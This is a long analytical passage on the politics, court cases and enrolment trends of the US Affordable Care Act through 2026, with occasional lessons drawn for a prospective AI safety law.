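Jake Haselswerdt found a similar pattern in the 2014 elections for all 435 House seats. Turnout nearly always falls between a presidential election and the next midterm, but it fell less where Medicaid enrolment had grown more. Haselswerdt thought both new beneficiaries and angry opponents had probably contributed to the smaller drop. The border study gives some reason to doubt that opponents contributed much. Opponents tended to be richer and already registered, so a backlash would probably have raised turnout in richer counties as well and added few new registrations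 in poorer ones.

Medicaid may increase turnout only in the first election after people gain coverage. In 2008 Oregon used a lottery to decide which low-income adults could apply for a limited number of Medicaid places. Katherine Baicker and Amy Finkelstein found that Medicaid increased turnout by about 7 per cent in the presidential election that November, but they found no increase in later elections up to the 2010 midterm. Along the state borders, the effect also appeared in the first election after people gained coverage, the 2014 midterm, and was gone by 2016. High turnout in presidential elections might explain why it disappeared in 2016, but in Oregon the effect appeared in a presidential year.

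Taking coverage away seems to reduce voting. In the mid-2000s Tennessee removed about 170,000 people from Medicaid, 3 per cent of its population. Haselswerdt and Jamila Michener compared the state's 2002 and 2006 elections for governor and found that turnout fell more in counties that lost more coverage, according to Tradeoffs (2023). This complicates the idea that people fight hardest when they stand to lose something. The prospect of losing coverage may mobilise people, but those who have already lost it may be too ill, poor or discouraged to vote.

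Border comparisons are better than panels at isolating the effect of a policy, because most people did not choose which side of a state line to live on in order to get Medicaid. Clinton and Sances cite an estimate that at most about 1,600 people a year moved to any expansion state for this reason. But border comparisons measure only the added effect of the Medicaid expansion. People on both sides of the border had insurance marketplaces and protection for pre-existing conditions, and later faced the threat of repeal. A border comparison would miss any support for the law that these built everywhere. County data also do not show who voted or how.

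### Did Republicans avoid the marketplaces?

Amy Lerman, Meredith Sadin and Samuel Trachtman (2017) found that Republicans were less likely than otherwise similar Democrats to enrol in a marketplace plan. Their dislike of the law seems to have kept some of them from accepting its subsidies.

The researchers then ran a large field experiment in which they varied how they described the plans. When they played down the government's role and emphasised the private market, the gap between the parties closed. A law's sponsors may therefore attract more Republicans by making the government less visible, but those customers are then less likely to know that a federal law helped them.

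The gap must have narrowed a lot since then, or larger subsidies overcame it. According to KFF figures cited by Dionne and Keeney, 45 per cent of people who buy their own insurance are Republicans, and most of them buy it through the marketplaces. Congress still let the enhanced credits expire. Many of these customers may not have followed the dispute, or cared more about other issues when they voted.

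### Beneficiaries or the wider public?

The evidence points more towards the wider public than towards the law's beneficiaries. Most of the law's supporters do not say it helped them. People who gained insurance by 2014 noticed the improvement in their own lives but did not clearly become more supportive of the law. The rise in support in 2018 included many people who reported no personal benefit. Medicaid recipients became more likely to register to vote, but researchers found little sign of a lasting increase in their turnout.

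Beneficiaries could still have mattered indirectly. Their relatives, doctors and neighbours saw the law help them, and journalists and politicians could point to them in 2017 when describing what repeal would do. Surveys that divide the public into beneficiaries and everyone else are likely to miss this influence.

If the ACA's supporters came mostly from the wider public, then people can defend a law that doesn't benefit them directly, which is mildly encouraging for an AI safety law. But voters could easily imagine losing health insurance, because nearly everyone has been ill or knows someone who has, while an AI accident that has not happened is much harder to picture.

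### What the law cost the Democrats

The Democrats lost 63 House seats in November 2010, and with them control of the chamber. They also lost six seats in the Senate.

A president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and unemployment was above 9 per cent, so the ACA did not cause all of these losses. Brendan Nyhan and co-authors estimated its share in *One Vote out of Step?* (2012) by comparing Democrats who had voted for the law with those who had voted against it, adjusting for how their districts usually voted. Supporters of the law did significantly worse. Voters saw them as more liberal and further from their own views, which explained most of the difference.

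The researchers then simulated the election as if Democrats in competitive districts had opposed the law. They estimated that the party would have kept about 25 more seats, just enough for a majority.

This estimate is uncertain, partly because Democrats who voted no may have differed from their colleagues in ways the researchers couldn't measure. The simulated election is also odd, because the extra votes against the bill would have defeated it, and voters might then have punished Democrats for spending a year on health reform and failing. The estimate is best read as the electoral damage individual members suffered because of their own votes on the bill.

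By January 2026, 39 per cent of adults trusted the Democrats more on the future of the ACA and 24 per cent trusted the Republicans more, according to KFF. Most of the House Democrats who lost their seats in 2010 had been out of Congress for fifteen years by then.

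## The court rulings

Any help the ACA's constituencies gave it in court was less direct than their help in Congress, because voters can remove a senator who supports repeal, but federal judges serve for life. Opponents filed the first lawsuits minutes after Obama signed the law, and *The Affordable Care Act's Litigation Decade* (Gluck, Regan and Turret, 2020) counts seven Supreme Court cases in the ten years that followed. The table shows the rulings that mattered most for insurance coverage, and one from 2025.

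| Case | What the Court decided | Vote | Republican appointees in the majority | Democratic appointees in the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NFIB v. Sebelius (2012), on the mandate | The penalty for going uninsured is a valid tax | 5–4 | 1 of 5 | 4 of 4 |
| NFIB v. Sebelius (2012), on Medicaid | States may refuse the expansion and keep their existing Medicaid money | 7–2 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 4 |
| King v. Burwell (2015) | Customers of federally run marketplaces can get tax credits | 6–3 | 2 of 5 | 4 of 4 |
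| Maine Community Health Options v. United States (2020) | The government owes insurers the payments it promised | 8–1 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 4 |
| California v. Texas (2021) | The challengers had no right to sue | 7–2 | 4 of 6 | 3 of 3 |
| Kennedy v. Braidwood (2025) | The panel that decides which preventive care is free is lawfully appointed | 6–3 | 3 of 6 | 3 of 3 |

### The mandate and Medicaid in 2012

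Twenty-six states and the National Federation of Independent Business asked the Court to strike down the whole law. The government defended the individual mandate mainly as a regulation of interstate commerce. Five justices, including Chief Justice John Roberts, rejected this defence because the mandate forced people to buy something.

Ginsburg (2012), writing for the other four justices in *National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius*, replied that nearly everyone eventually uses health care, insured or not. In 2008 hospitals and doctors gave uninsured people $43 billion in unpaid care. They recovered the money by charging other patients more. Congress had found that this added over $1,000 a year to the average family's premiums.

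Roberts then joined these four in upholding the mandate as a tax, because people could lawfully choose to go uninsured and pay, and the payments raised revenue.

The government did worse on Medicaid, where the Court found that the law coerced the states. A state that refused the expansion risked losing all its federal Medicaid money, including the money for people already covered. That money came to about 10 per cent of an average state's budget, and Roberts called the threat a "gun to the head". In 1987 the Court had let Congress withhold 5 per cent of a state's federal highway money to make it raise its drinking age. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Medicaid and Federal Grant Conditions After NFIB v. Sebelius*, no court before 2012 had found that a condition on federal money coerced a state.

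When judges find one part of a law unconstitutional, they must decide whether the rest can stand without it, a question called severability. They usually ask what Congress would have wanted. In this case the Court removed only the threat to states' existing Medicaid money, so states could decline the expansion. The four dissenters would have struck down the whole law, so the ACA survived by one vote.

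### Four words in the tax code

The ACA required each state to set up a marketplace, and the federal government to set one up where a state did not. But the section on premium tax credits made them available to people who enrolled through a marketplace "established by the State". By 2015 only 16 states and the District of Columbia had established their own. The tax authorities paid credits in the other 34 states anyway.

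Four people in Virginia sued because they did not want the credits. Without credits, insurance would have cost them more than 8 per cent of their income, which would have exempted them from the mandate.

Five or six million people could have lost their credits if the four plaintiffs had won. Many healthy customers would have left, and premiums would have spiralled upwards for the rest. In *King v. Burwell* (2015), Roberts wrote for the Supreme Court that Congress could not plausibly have wanted a system that would collapse in any state that declined to run a marketplace. He conceded that the plaintiffs' arguments from the plain meaning of the words were strong, but found the phrase ambiguous when read with the rest of the law.

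In *King v. Burwell and the Triumph of Selective Contextualism*, Adler and Cannon (2015), who had helped develop the case, accuse the Court of rewriting the law. They argue that the phrase was a deliberate incentive for states to cooperate. Some Democratic senators, whose votes the sponsors needed, had insisted on state-run marketplaces. In January 2010, 11 House Democrats from Texas warned that people in uncooperative states might get no benefit from the bill.

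Adler and Cannon found no discussion of this incentive in the *Congressional Record*, which seriously weakens their account, because an incentive works only if states know about it. People involved in writing the law later told the *New York Times* that the wording was a mistake.

The phrase stayed in the law because Democrats lost their sixtieth Senate vote before they could merge the Senate bill with the House bill, as they had expected to do. They could probably have corrected the phrase in the reconciliation bill that followed, since tax credits affect the budget, but nobody seems to have noticed the problem in time.

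### Money promised to insurers

The ACA set up a three-year programme called risk corridors to persuade insurers to sell plans to customers whose costs nobody could predict. Insurers paid into the programme if their costs were well below a target and received payments if their costs were well above it. Insurers lost more than expected, partly because Obama had let people keep older plans, which kept many of them out of the new marketplaces.

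Congress then added a clause to its annual spending bills that barred the health department from using other funds to cover the shortfall. Insurers received 12.6 per cent of what they were due. Gluck's *Holding Congress to its Word* cites estimates that 18 insurers left the marketplaces and nearly a million people lost their plans as a result. The clause also contributed to the closure of most of the nonprofit insurers the ACA created.

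In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that the government still owed the money, about $12 billion, because Congress had restricted the funds but never repealed the promise to pay. The ruling came too late for the insurers that had already closed, so it did little to repair the damage to the marketplaces.

### The mandate without a penalty

After Congress cut the mandate's penalty to zero, Texas and other Republican-led states sued again. They argued that the mandate no longer counted as a tax because it raised no money, so it had lost its legal basis. They also argued that the rest of the ACA, including the Medicaid expansion, was therefore invalid, because Congress had written in 2010 that the mandate was "essential" to the insurance market. A federal judge in Texas agreed in December 2018.

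The Supreme Court dismissed the case in 2021 because the plaintiffs lacked standing, which is the right to bring a case in federal court. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Dismisses Challenge to the Affordable Care Act* (2021), a plaintiff has standing only if they suffered a concrete injury, the defendant's conduct caused it, and a ruling is likely to remedy it.

Two Texas consultants said the mandate harmed them because they felt obliged to obey it by buying insurance. The Court answered that nobody could punish them for ignoring it, so the government had not caused their expense and a judge had nothing to forbid. The states said the mandate had pushed more people into Medicaid at state expense, but they had little evidence that anyone joined because of a rule without a penalty.

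The states also argued that other parts of the ACA, which clearly cost them money, could not be separated from the mandate. Under this theory, someone could challenge an entire law because of a flaw in a clause that did not affect them. Justices Samuel Alito and Neil Gorsuch accepted the theory in dissent. The majority declined to consider it, so future challengers could try it again.

### Preventive care

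The ACA requires most private insurers to cover certain preventive services, such as cancer screening, without charging the patient. An outside panel of experts, the US Preventive Services Task Force, chooses many of these services. Businesses in Texas, some with religious objections to covering drugs that prevent HIV, argued that the panel had so much power that the president had to appoint its members with the Senate's approval.

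The Court rejected this argument in June 2025. Six justices held that the health secretary could appoint the panel's members because the secretary can dismiss them and block their recommendations. The Trump administration had defended the panel on these grounds. The ruling kept free preventive care in place, but it also confirmed that a secretary who dislikes the panel's advice has considerable power over the panel.

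The Court had earlier narrowed another preventive benefit, free contraception. In 2014 it let some companies refuse to provide contraception on religious grounds, and in 2020 it upheld much broader exemptions. Scheffler notes that the government itself estimated the broader exemptions would end free contraceptive coverage for between 70,500 and 126,400 women.

### What optional Medicaid cost, and how it spread

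The 2012 Medicaid decision did more lasting damage to coverage than any other ruling. The government had expected about 16 million more people to enrol in Medicaid by the end of the decade if every state took part. At the start of 2025, ten states were still refusing to take part: Alabama, Florida, Georgia, Kansas, Mississippi, South Carolina, Tennessee, Texas, Wisconsin and Wyoming.

Congress had assumed that Medicaid would cover everyone near or below the poverty level, so it generally gave marketplace credits only to people above that level. In a state that refused the expansion, an adult could therefore be too poor to get help with premiums. Scheffler puts the number of poor adults left without an affordable option at about two million in 2023. One study that Scheffler cites estimated that 15,600 older adults died prematurely over four years because their states had not expanded Medicaid.

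Yet the expansion kept spreading after Republicans won the White House and both houses of Congress in 2016. Nine more states adopted it. Voters approved it by ballot measure in seven of them: Maine in 2017, Idaho, Nebraska and Utah in 2018, Missouri and Oklahoma in 2020, and South Dakota in 2022. Trump carried all of these except Maine in both 2016 and 2020. Republican-led legislatures passed it in the other two states, Virginia and North Carolina.

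Ballot measures let people vote to expand Medicaid without voting for a Democrat. After Maine's voters approved expansion, the governor refused to carry it out, and it began only under a successor. Missouri's voters also approved it, but the legislature would not fund it until the state's highest court intervened. Ballot measures are unlikely to expand Medicaid in all the remaining states, because most of them do not let citizens put such a question to a vote.

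By making the Medicaid expansion optional, the Court may have helped the law, because Republican officials could adopt the expansion on their own terms. But the ruling also left the ACA with fewer defenders in 2017, when most Republican senators came from states that had not expanded Medicaid. If the Court had upheld the expansion as written, all of those states would probably have adopted it.

### Did the law's beneficiaries influence the judges?

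The Democratic appointees nearly always voted for the outcome that kept the law working. The exceptions in the table are Stephen Breyer and Elena Kagan, who joined Roberts on Medicaid in 2012. The Republican appointees divided on every ruling except the Medicaid one.

Gluck and Scott-Railton (2020), in *Affordable Care Act Entrenchment*, argue that the law became entrenched legally as well as politically and financially, and that the Supreme Court has treated it differently from other laws. In their view, the compromises that had disappointed reformers made it more resilient. Because the law left so much to states and private insurers, a hostile president controlled less of it, and many organisations had planned around it.

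Gluck sees this change in the Court's opinions. In 2012 five justices were suspicious of Congress's reasons for the mandate. In 2015 Roberts explained at length how the law worked and tried to preserve what Congress had planned. Eight justices enforced Congress's promises to insurers in 2020, when the insurers' lawyer was Paul Clement, who had argued against the ACA in 2012. Gluck and Scott-Railton also think the Court would have found it very hard to make the Medicaid expansion optional if people had already been enrolled.

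In *Constitutional Culture, Partisan Politics, and the Failed Campaign*, the law professor Bagley suggests that the law's beneficiaries influenced the 2021 case through the Republican Party. Judges find an argument more reasonable when people they respect endorse it. In the 2012 litigation, the challengers' allies filed 59 supporting briefs, including one from Mitch McConnell and dozens of other Republican senators. In 2021 there were only five, all from minor groups. By then, Republican leaders feared that voters would blame them if millions of people lost coverage.

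The opposing view is that ordinary legal doctrine explains the results. Adler, who had helped build the 2015 case, dismissed the last challenge as too clever. As Bagley reports, Adler thought the first two challenges rested on principles that conservative judges take seriously, such as limits on federal power and close reading of a law's text, but that the last required judges to abandon conservative views on standing and severability. Whittington, a political scientist, argues that Roberts made only small adjustments to constitutional law in 2012.

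Bagley replies that the arguments in the 2021 case were bad but usable. Five of the nine Republican-appointed judges who heard it, counting the lower courts, sided with the challengers, and none of the nine wrote an opinion rejecting the challengers' claims about the mandate or severability. That makes it hard to believe that legal doctrine forced the result. But the shortage of briefs is ambiguous evidence, since Republican groups may have filed so few because they expected to lose.

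The ACA came closest to being struck down in 2012, before its main benefits had begun, so the entrenchment argument cannot explain its survival that year by pointing to people who relied on those benefits. The wider margins in later cases may partly reflect weaker challenges, because opponents naturally tried their best arguments first. Clarence Thomas voted with the majority in 2021 but maintained that the Court had decided both earlier challenges wrongly, so his vote does not suggest that he had changed his mind about the law.

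The 2015 ruling is the one that beneficiaries are most likely to have influenced, because Roberts relied heavily on the harm that ending the credits would cause. But his opinion was about what Congress had intended in 2010, and he could have reasoned the same way before anyone had enrolled. The beneficiaries may have made the harm more vivid to the justices, but there is no way to tell from the opinions whether they did.

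### Drafting choices that created the risk

Several of these cases arose from choices the sponsors could have made differently. Congress called the mandate's charge a "penalty" rather than a tax, which made it easier to argue that it had used the wrong constitutional power. It threatened states with the loss of all their Medicaid money, when a smaller threat might have survived in court. Scheffler thinks that charging states a small share of the cost probably also gave them standing to sue.

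Congress also left out a severability clause, a standard sentence saying that the rest of a law should survive if a court strikes down one part. Judges don't treat the omission as decisive, but the clause would have made it harder to argue that the whole ACA had to be struck down along with the mandate. Congress also promised insurers money without a secure source for it, which made it easy for later opponents to withhold it.

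Many laws contain mistakes like these, and Congress can usually correct them with a short bill. The ACA's opponents had no reason to help pass one, since every error was a possible way to bring down the law. The sponsors of an AI safety law passed by one party should expect its opponents to exploit errors in the same way. Their law would probably avoid the constitutional problem with the mandate, because it would regulate companies that already sell a product. But those companies could easily show standing to sue, since complying would cost them money, and they could afford to litigate over every ambiguous phrase.

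## Weakening without repeal: orders, budgets and expiring subsidies

Opponents who can neither repeal a law nor persuade judges to strike it down can still weaken it. A president can run it badly, and Congress can change its taxes and spending in a budget bill. If part of the law has an end date, opponents only have to block an extension. All three have happened to the ACA. So far, the expiry of the enhanced credits has probably cost more people their coverage than anything a president did alone.

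### Orders from the president

Critics speak of "administrative sabotage" when officials use their control of a programme to make it work worse. In August 2017, for example, the first Trump administration announced that it would cut advertising for the marketplaces from $100 million to $10 million. It also reduced grants to navigators, the local groups that help people enrol, by about 40 per cent, and shortened the sign-up period on HealthCare.gov, the federal website that most states use, from three months to six weeks.

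Sign-ups fell only slightly, from 12.2 million for 2017 to 11.8 million for 2018. Existing customers did not need an advertisement to renew, and states with their own marketplaces could keep advertising.

In 2018 the administration also let insurers sell short-term plans that lasted up to a year, with renewals for up to three years in total. The Obama administration had limited them to three months. Insurers can refuse to sell these plans to sick people and can leave out maternity care or prescription drugs, so healthy people may find them much cheaper. The plans could draw healthy people out of the marketplaces, but most marketplace customers had little reason to switch because they could not use a premium tax credit to buy one. The Biden administration limited the plans to four months in 2024.

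### How silver loading turned a cut into a larger subsidy

The administration's most direct attack was to stop the cost-sharing payments to insurers on October 12, 2017. It argued that Congress had never provided money for them, as a federal judge had ruled in 2016 in a case brought by House Republicans.

Insurers raised premiums to pay for the deductible discounts they still owed lower-income customers. Customers can get these discounts only with a silver plan, and most states let insurers add the whole cost to the price of silver plans. This practice, called silver loading, also raised the premium tax credit, because the benchmark plan used to calculate the credit is a silver plan.

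Suppose a customer's income requires a contribution of $200 a month:

| Monthly amount | Before silver loading | After silver loading |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark silver premium | $400 | $480 |
| Customer's contribution | $200 | $200 |
| Tax credit (benchmark minus contribution) | $200 | $280 |
| Bronze premium | $300 | $300 |
| Customer's cost for the bronze plan | $100 | $20 |

A customer who keeps the benchmark plan still pays $200. One who chooses the bronze plan saves $80, and would pay nothing if the benchmark premium reached $500.

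The Treasury paid for this by giving a larger credit to every subsidised customer, including those who earned too much to get the discounts. In August 2017 the Congressional Budget Office had estimated that ending the payments would add $194 billion to federal deficits over ten years. People without credits also faced higher silver premiums, though many could buy a bronze plan or a cheaper silver plan outside the marketplace.

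The subsidy formula offset the attack because it fixes what the customer pays and makes the Treasury cover the rest. The credits are part of the tax system and have permanent funding, so a president cannot stop them by declaring that Congress has not provided the money. State regulators had to cooperate, and they had good reason to do so because the extra money came from the federal government.

Silver loading may still be protecting the marketplaces. Texas requires heavy silver loading, which can make bronze plans free or nearly free. KFF's *How Has ACA Marketplace Enrollment Changed Across States in 2026?* (2026) suggests that this helped limit the fall in paid enrolment there to 4 per cent, compared with 15 per cent across the states that use HealthCare.gov.

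The formula protects customers when insurers raise premiums, but not when Congress raises the contribution or ends their eligibility. An AI safety law that mainly imposed duties on companies would lack even this protection, because no formula would compensate if a president told officials to stop checking developers' safety tests.

### The removal of 760,000 people

The second Trump administration has presented its marketplace changes largely as a campaign against fraud. On September 22, 2026, Vice President JD Vance announced that the government would remove 760,000 people who, officials alleged, did not exist or had fraudulent enrolments. *Trump administration to remove 760,000 Affordable Care Act enrollees over fraud claims* (Hussein, 2026) reported that officials expected to save $2.2 billion and would check another 419,000 enrolments. Officials also stopped admitting new brokers for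 six months. *New ACA identity checks delay health insurance enrollment* (Langford and Keemahill, 2026) reported that nearly half of the people removed in 2026 were in Texas.

The government's case rests partly on how brokers earn money. Insurers pay them $5 to $30 a month for each person they enrol. From 2021, people earning between one and one and a half times the poverty level could get a benchmark plan for free. *ACA Exchange Enrollment in 2026*, a federal health department report by Nelson, Malani and colleagues, argues that a dishonest broker could therefore sign up someone who would never receive a bill and might never find out. It adds that some brokers could enrol people through HealthCare.gov's partner websites without proving the customer's identity.

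Some of the fraud was real. In 2025 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the federal marketplace, HealthCare.gov, cancelled coverage for 250,000 people whom brokers had enrolled without their consent. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, applied for 2024 and 2025 coverage in the names of 24 invented people, and the marketplace approved subsidised coverage for almost all of them. The test showed that the marketplace's checks were weak, but not how common fraud was.

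It is less clear that all 760,000 people were fraudulent or fictitious. *REVEALED* (Diamond, 2026) reports that Mehmet Oz, who heads CMS, said officials identified them partly by their lack of health care use. Healthy people with genuine insurance can also go a year without using it. When a reporter asked about mistakes, Vance said officials sent letters and visited people's homes, according to ABC News' *Vance’s anti-fraud task force to remove 750,000 allegedly fraudulent enrollments from Obamacare* (2026). Richard Neal, the senior Democrat on the House tax committee, accused the administration of taking coverage away after already making it harder to get.

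Removing a fictitious person takes coverage from nobody, saves public money and arguably makes the law work better. The harm comes from removing eligible people, or from checks so strict that eligible people give up.

In 2025 the administration tried to tighten the rules by requiring more proof of income and by charging many people whose free plans renewed automatically $5 a month until they confirmed that they were eligible. A federal court in Maryland suspended important parts of these changes that August. In June 2026 the administration issued another rule, which allows some plans with 30 per cent higher out-of-pocket costs and others with no set network of doctors and hospitals, according to Appleby's *Long-Awaited Rule Aims To Boost ACA Choices While Embracing Higher Deductibles* (2026).

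### The mandate penalty and the 2025 budget law

Congress can make changes that a president cannot. In December 2017, less than five months after the "skinny" repeal failed, Republicans used a tax bill to cut the penalty for going uninsured to zero starting in 2019. The Congressional Budget Office expected this to leave 4 million more people uninsured in 2019 and 13 million more in 2027. It also expected the government to save $338 billion over ten years, mostly because fewer people would use Medicaid or tax credits. Those projected savings helped Republicans pay for their tax cuts.

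The effect seems to have been much smaller. Marketplace sign-ups were about 11.4 million for both 2019 and 2020. Nelson and colleagues estimate that 28.9 million people under 65 were uninsured in 2019 and 25.4 million in 2023. Larger subsidies and pandemic rules that kept people on Medicaid helped lower the later figure, so it does not prove that the penalty had no effect. But premiums did not spiral upwards, partly because the credits protected subsidised customers from increases.

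The budget law of July 2025 is a much greater threat to coverage. Republicans passed it under budget rules that let them do without Democratic votes, as Fortune (2025) reported. The law also cut clean-energy tax credits. Its main health provisions include:

- **Work requirements.** From January 2027, most adults in the Medicaid expansion must show 80 hours a month of work, study or volunteering, unless they qualify for an exemption.
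- **More frequent checks.** States must check whether adults in the expansion are still eligible every six months instead of once a year.
- **Limits on state funding.** States that expanded Medicaid must gradually reduce the taxes on hospitals and other providers that they use to pay their share of its costs.
- **Repayment of credits.** Marketplace customers who earn more than they predicted must repay the whole of any excess credit. The law removed the limits on these repayments, as Gaba (2026), in *Hobbling towards Enrollment*, explains.
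- **Immigrants.** Many lawfully present immigrants lose their tax credits in 2027. This could eventually leave another million people uninsured, Hussein reported.
- **Renewal.** From 2028, customers must confirm that they are eligible before they receive a credit, so they can no longer rely on automatic renewal to keep it.

The Congressional Budget Office estimated that 10 million more people would be uninsured in 2034 with the law than without it, about 7.5 million because of the Medicaid changes and 2.1 million because of the marketplace changes. The office attributed 5.3 million to the work requirements. These estimates do not include the effect of the enhanced credits expiring.

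Work requirements can take Medicaid away from people who do work, because they must also report that work. Arkansas tried a requirement in 2018, and about 18,000 people lost Medicaid within months. Many had failed to report their hours or did not know about the rule.

The 2025 law weakens the prediction that Congress will remove burdens and leave payments alone. Congress kept the ACA's promise to pay 90 per cent of the expansion's costs, which governors had defended in 2017, but made it harder for individuals to stay enrolled. The ACA's sponsors had faced voters in 2010, before most of its benefits arrived. Republicans scheduled the work requirements to start two months after the 2026 midterm elections, so that they would face voters before many of the losses took effect.

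### Credits with an end date

The enhanced credits began in 2021 as pandemic relief. They capped a household's contribution towards a benchmark plan at 8.5 per cent of its income, with no upper income limit on eligibility, and required nothing from the poorest customers. Congress extended them in 2022 through the end of 2025. Democrats passed the 2021 and 2022 laws through reconciliation and, as with the Affordable Care Act itself, without a Republican vote.

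The pandemic gave Democrats a reason to make the credits temporary at first, and cost was a reason to keep them temporary. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the three-year extension in 2022 would cost about $64 billion. In September 2025 it estimated that making the credits permanent would cost $350 billion over ten years. A short extension left more money for other parts of the 2022 bill, which needed every Democratic vote in an evenly divided Senate. Some Democrats may also have assumed that no later Congress would dare to let the credits lapse.

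The expiry hit hardest just above four times the poverty level, where the credit disappears completely. For 2026 coverage the cut-off was $62,600 for a single person, according to KFF's *The Average Marketplace Deductible Grew by About $1,000 Per Person in 2026* (2026). Take a single 60-year-old who earns $63,000, and suppose that the benchmark plan cost $12,000 in 2025:

- In 2025 the customer contributed 8.5 per cent of income, or $5,355, and the credit paid the other $6,645.
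- In 2026 insurers raised benchmark premiums by an average of 26 per cent, which would bring this plan to $15,120. The customer now gets no credit and pays all of it, or 24 per cent of income.
- A neighbour of the same age who earns $62,000 still gets a credit. The contribution rate at that income is 9.96 per cent, so the neighbour pays about $6,175 and the credit is about $8,945.

Earning $1,000 more would therefore cost the neighbour almost $9,000 in lost credit.

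Most customers earned less than this and kept a smaller credit. Before the expiry, KFF's *Higher premium payments could await most Marketplace enrollees* (2025) estimated that the average subsidised customer would pay $1,904 a year to keep the same plan, up 114 per cent from $888. The average payment among everyone who signed up rose by only 58 per cent, from $113 to $178 a month, because many moved to cheaper plans. The share who chose bronze plans rose from 30 to 40 per cent, and the average deductible rose from $2,759 to $3,786, so customers who moved to cheaper plans risked higher bills if they fell ill.

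### Majorities that could not extend the credits

Democrats demanded an extension of the expiring subsidies before they would vote to fund the government, which led to a 43-day shutdown in autumn 2025. It ended when a small group of moderate Democratic senators made a deal with Republicans. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, promised Democrats a December vote on a health bill of their choice, according to News From The States.

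Senate Democrats chose a three-year extension of the subsidies with no other changes. On December 11 it received 51 votes to 48, nine short of the sixty it needed. Four Republicans supported it: Susan Collins, Lisa Murkowski, Josh Hawley and Dan Sullivan. Sullivan had voted for repeal in 2017. A Republican alternative, which would have put $1,000 to $1,500 into health savings accounts for some customers, also fell short of sixty, with 51 votes to 48, according to Axios' *Senate rejects rival Obamacare bills* (2025).

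Speaker Mike Johnson refused to hold a House vote on an extension. Members can force a vote without the Speaker's consent if 218 of them sign a discharge petition. On December 17, four Republicans from competitive districts gave the Democrats' petition the signatures it needed. One of them, Brian Fitzpatrick of Pennsylvania, said, "We report to our constituents" (quoted in Dionne and Keeney).

The House passed the three-year extension on January 8, 2026, by 230–196, a week after the credits had expired. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the bill would cost $80.6 billion and increase the number of people with insurance in 2028 by 4 million, according to WHYY's *U.S. House passes bill to extend health care subsidies* (2026). The Senate did not pass it. Collins and Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, proposed a compromise, but negotiators could not agree on abortion coverage, and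 the talks collapsed (KFF Health News' *Senate Efforts To Revive ACA Subsidies ‘Effectively Over,’ Snubbing Millions*).

Majorities in both chambers supported extending the expiring subsidies within a month of each other, but the extension failed because it lacked the sixty votes it needed in the Senate. In 2017, a simple majority of senators had been enough to save the permanent benefits.

Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, but Trump can still veto their bills (CBS News, *Democrats' election rout is poised to dramatically reorder federal health policy*, 2026). Hakeem Jeffries, who is in line to become Speaker, has promised an early vote on the credits. *ACA Subsidies Deadline* (Henderson, 2026) reports that the bill would again need sixty votes in the Senate and that Trump posted an image of the word "VETO" on election night. The new Congress first meets on January 3, 2027, after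 the December 15 deadline for coverage that starts in January.

### Three ways to count the fall in enrolment

The size of the decline depends on what one counts:

| Measure | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-ups, including automatic renewals | 24.3 million | 23.1 million | −5% |
| Effectuated enrolment in February | 21.8 million | 19.2 million | −12% |
| Average enrolment over the year | 22.3 million | 17.5 million (projected) | −21.5% |

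CMS's March press release, *Exchange Coverage Remains Near Record High as 23.1 Million Enroll in 2026* (2026), used the first measure, sign-ups, which includes people who never paid. Insurers also generally give returning customers with tax credits three months to catch up on missed premiums before ending their coverage, so many losses appear in the data only in spring. The yearly average also reflects people who stop paying later.

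The health department counted 22.1 million paying customers in February 2025, while KFF uses a separate CMS count of 21.8 million. The two counts may date from different times. With the higher figure, the decline is 13 per cent instead of 12.

About 90 per cent of people who signed up for 2025 had paid coverage that February, compared with 83 per cent in 2026. In Louisiana, sign-ups rose by 1 per cent while paid enrolment fell by 27 per cent, so sign-up figures alone would not have shown the harm done by the subsidies' expiry.

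Enrolment probably kept falling after February, when the federal monthly data end. Gaba (2026), in *Mississippi*, quotes the state's insurance commissioner as saying that enrolment fell from about 335,000 in 2025 to around 125,000 people still paying in August 2026. The two figures may not measure quite the same thing, but the drop is too large for different definitions alone to explain.

New Mexico was the only state to replace the lost federal credits in full, and the only one where paid enrolment grew, by 14 per cent. Of the people who signed up there, 96 per cent had paid coverage in February, the highest rate in the country. Eight other states replaced part of the money, and enrolment fell in all eight, but by less than the national average. New Mexico may differ from other states in ways that also affected enrolment, but its result suggests that many people elsewhere would have stayed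 if their credits had continued.

### Did people leave because of cost or fraud?

The administration has a different explanation. Nelson and colleagues attribute the entire 2.9 million drop in paid enrolment to the removal or blocking of improper enrolments. They estimate that 5.6 million enrolments were improper in 2025, using a calculation of roughly this form:

suspected improper enrolment = total enrolment − 2019 enrolment − growth from known sources

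The known sources of growth include people who had lost Medicaid, left a small employer's plan or previously been uninsured. The researchers estimate this growth at 6.1 million people and use the same figure before and after the credits expired. They therefore assume that legitimate enrolment did not change, so their method cannot detect anyone who left because of cost.

About 1.5 million of the 2.9 million had lost subsidies because they also had Medicaid, had not authorised the enrolment, or had not filed the necessary tax forms. Someone who is ineligible because of a missing tax form can still be a real person. The remaining 1.4 million is an estimate of how many people other new rules removed or kept out.

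Other evidence in the report is stronger. Since 2024, about half of the people whom HealthCare.gov automatically moved from a free plan to one with a premium have not paid it, compared with 18 per cent in earlier years. The increase began before the enhanced credits expired. By May 2026, 27.8 per cent of people in free plans had also cancelled, which the price of the plan cannot explain.

The report also argues that brokers accounted for a disproportionate share of cancellations, because they had assisted with more than 80 per cent of them. But by its own figures, brokers handled 78 per cent of active plan selections in 2024, so their share of cancellations looks roughly proportionate. The Paragon Health Institute, a conservative think tank, believes the government's estimate of remaining improper enrolments is one to two million too low.

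There is also good evidence that cost mattered. People above the income cut-off made up 7 per cent of marketplace customers in 2025 but accounted for 48 per cent of the decline in sign-ups. They had not qualified for the free benchmark plans that the government blames for fraud. *Emerging State Data Paint a Bleak Picture of 2026 Marketplace Enrollment*, by Pogue and Corlette, reports that middle-income customers in California who lost their credits cancelled at twice the previous year's rate. The poorest customers, whom state subsidies protected from higher premiums, were the only group less likely to cancel than the year before.

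Comparisons between states don't settle whether cost or fraud better explains the fall in paid enrolment. Enrolment fell by 6 per cent in states that run their own marketplaces and by 15 per cent in states that use HealthCare.gov. States with their own marketplaces offered more subsidies and help, which fits the cost explanation. But brokers could skip identity checks only on HealthCare.gov, so the fraud explanation predicts the same pattern.

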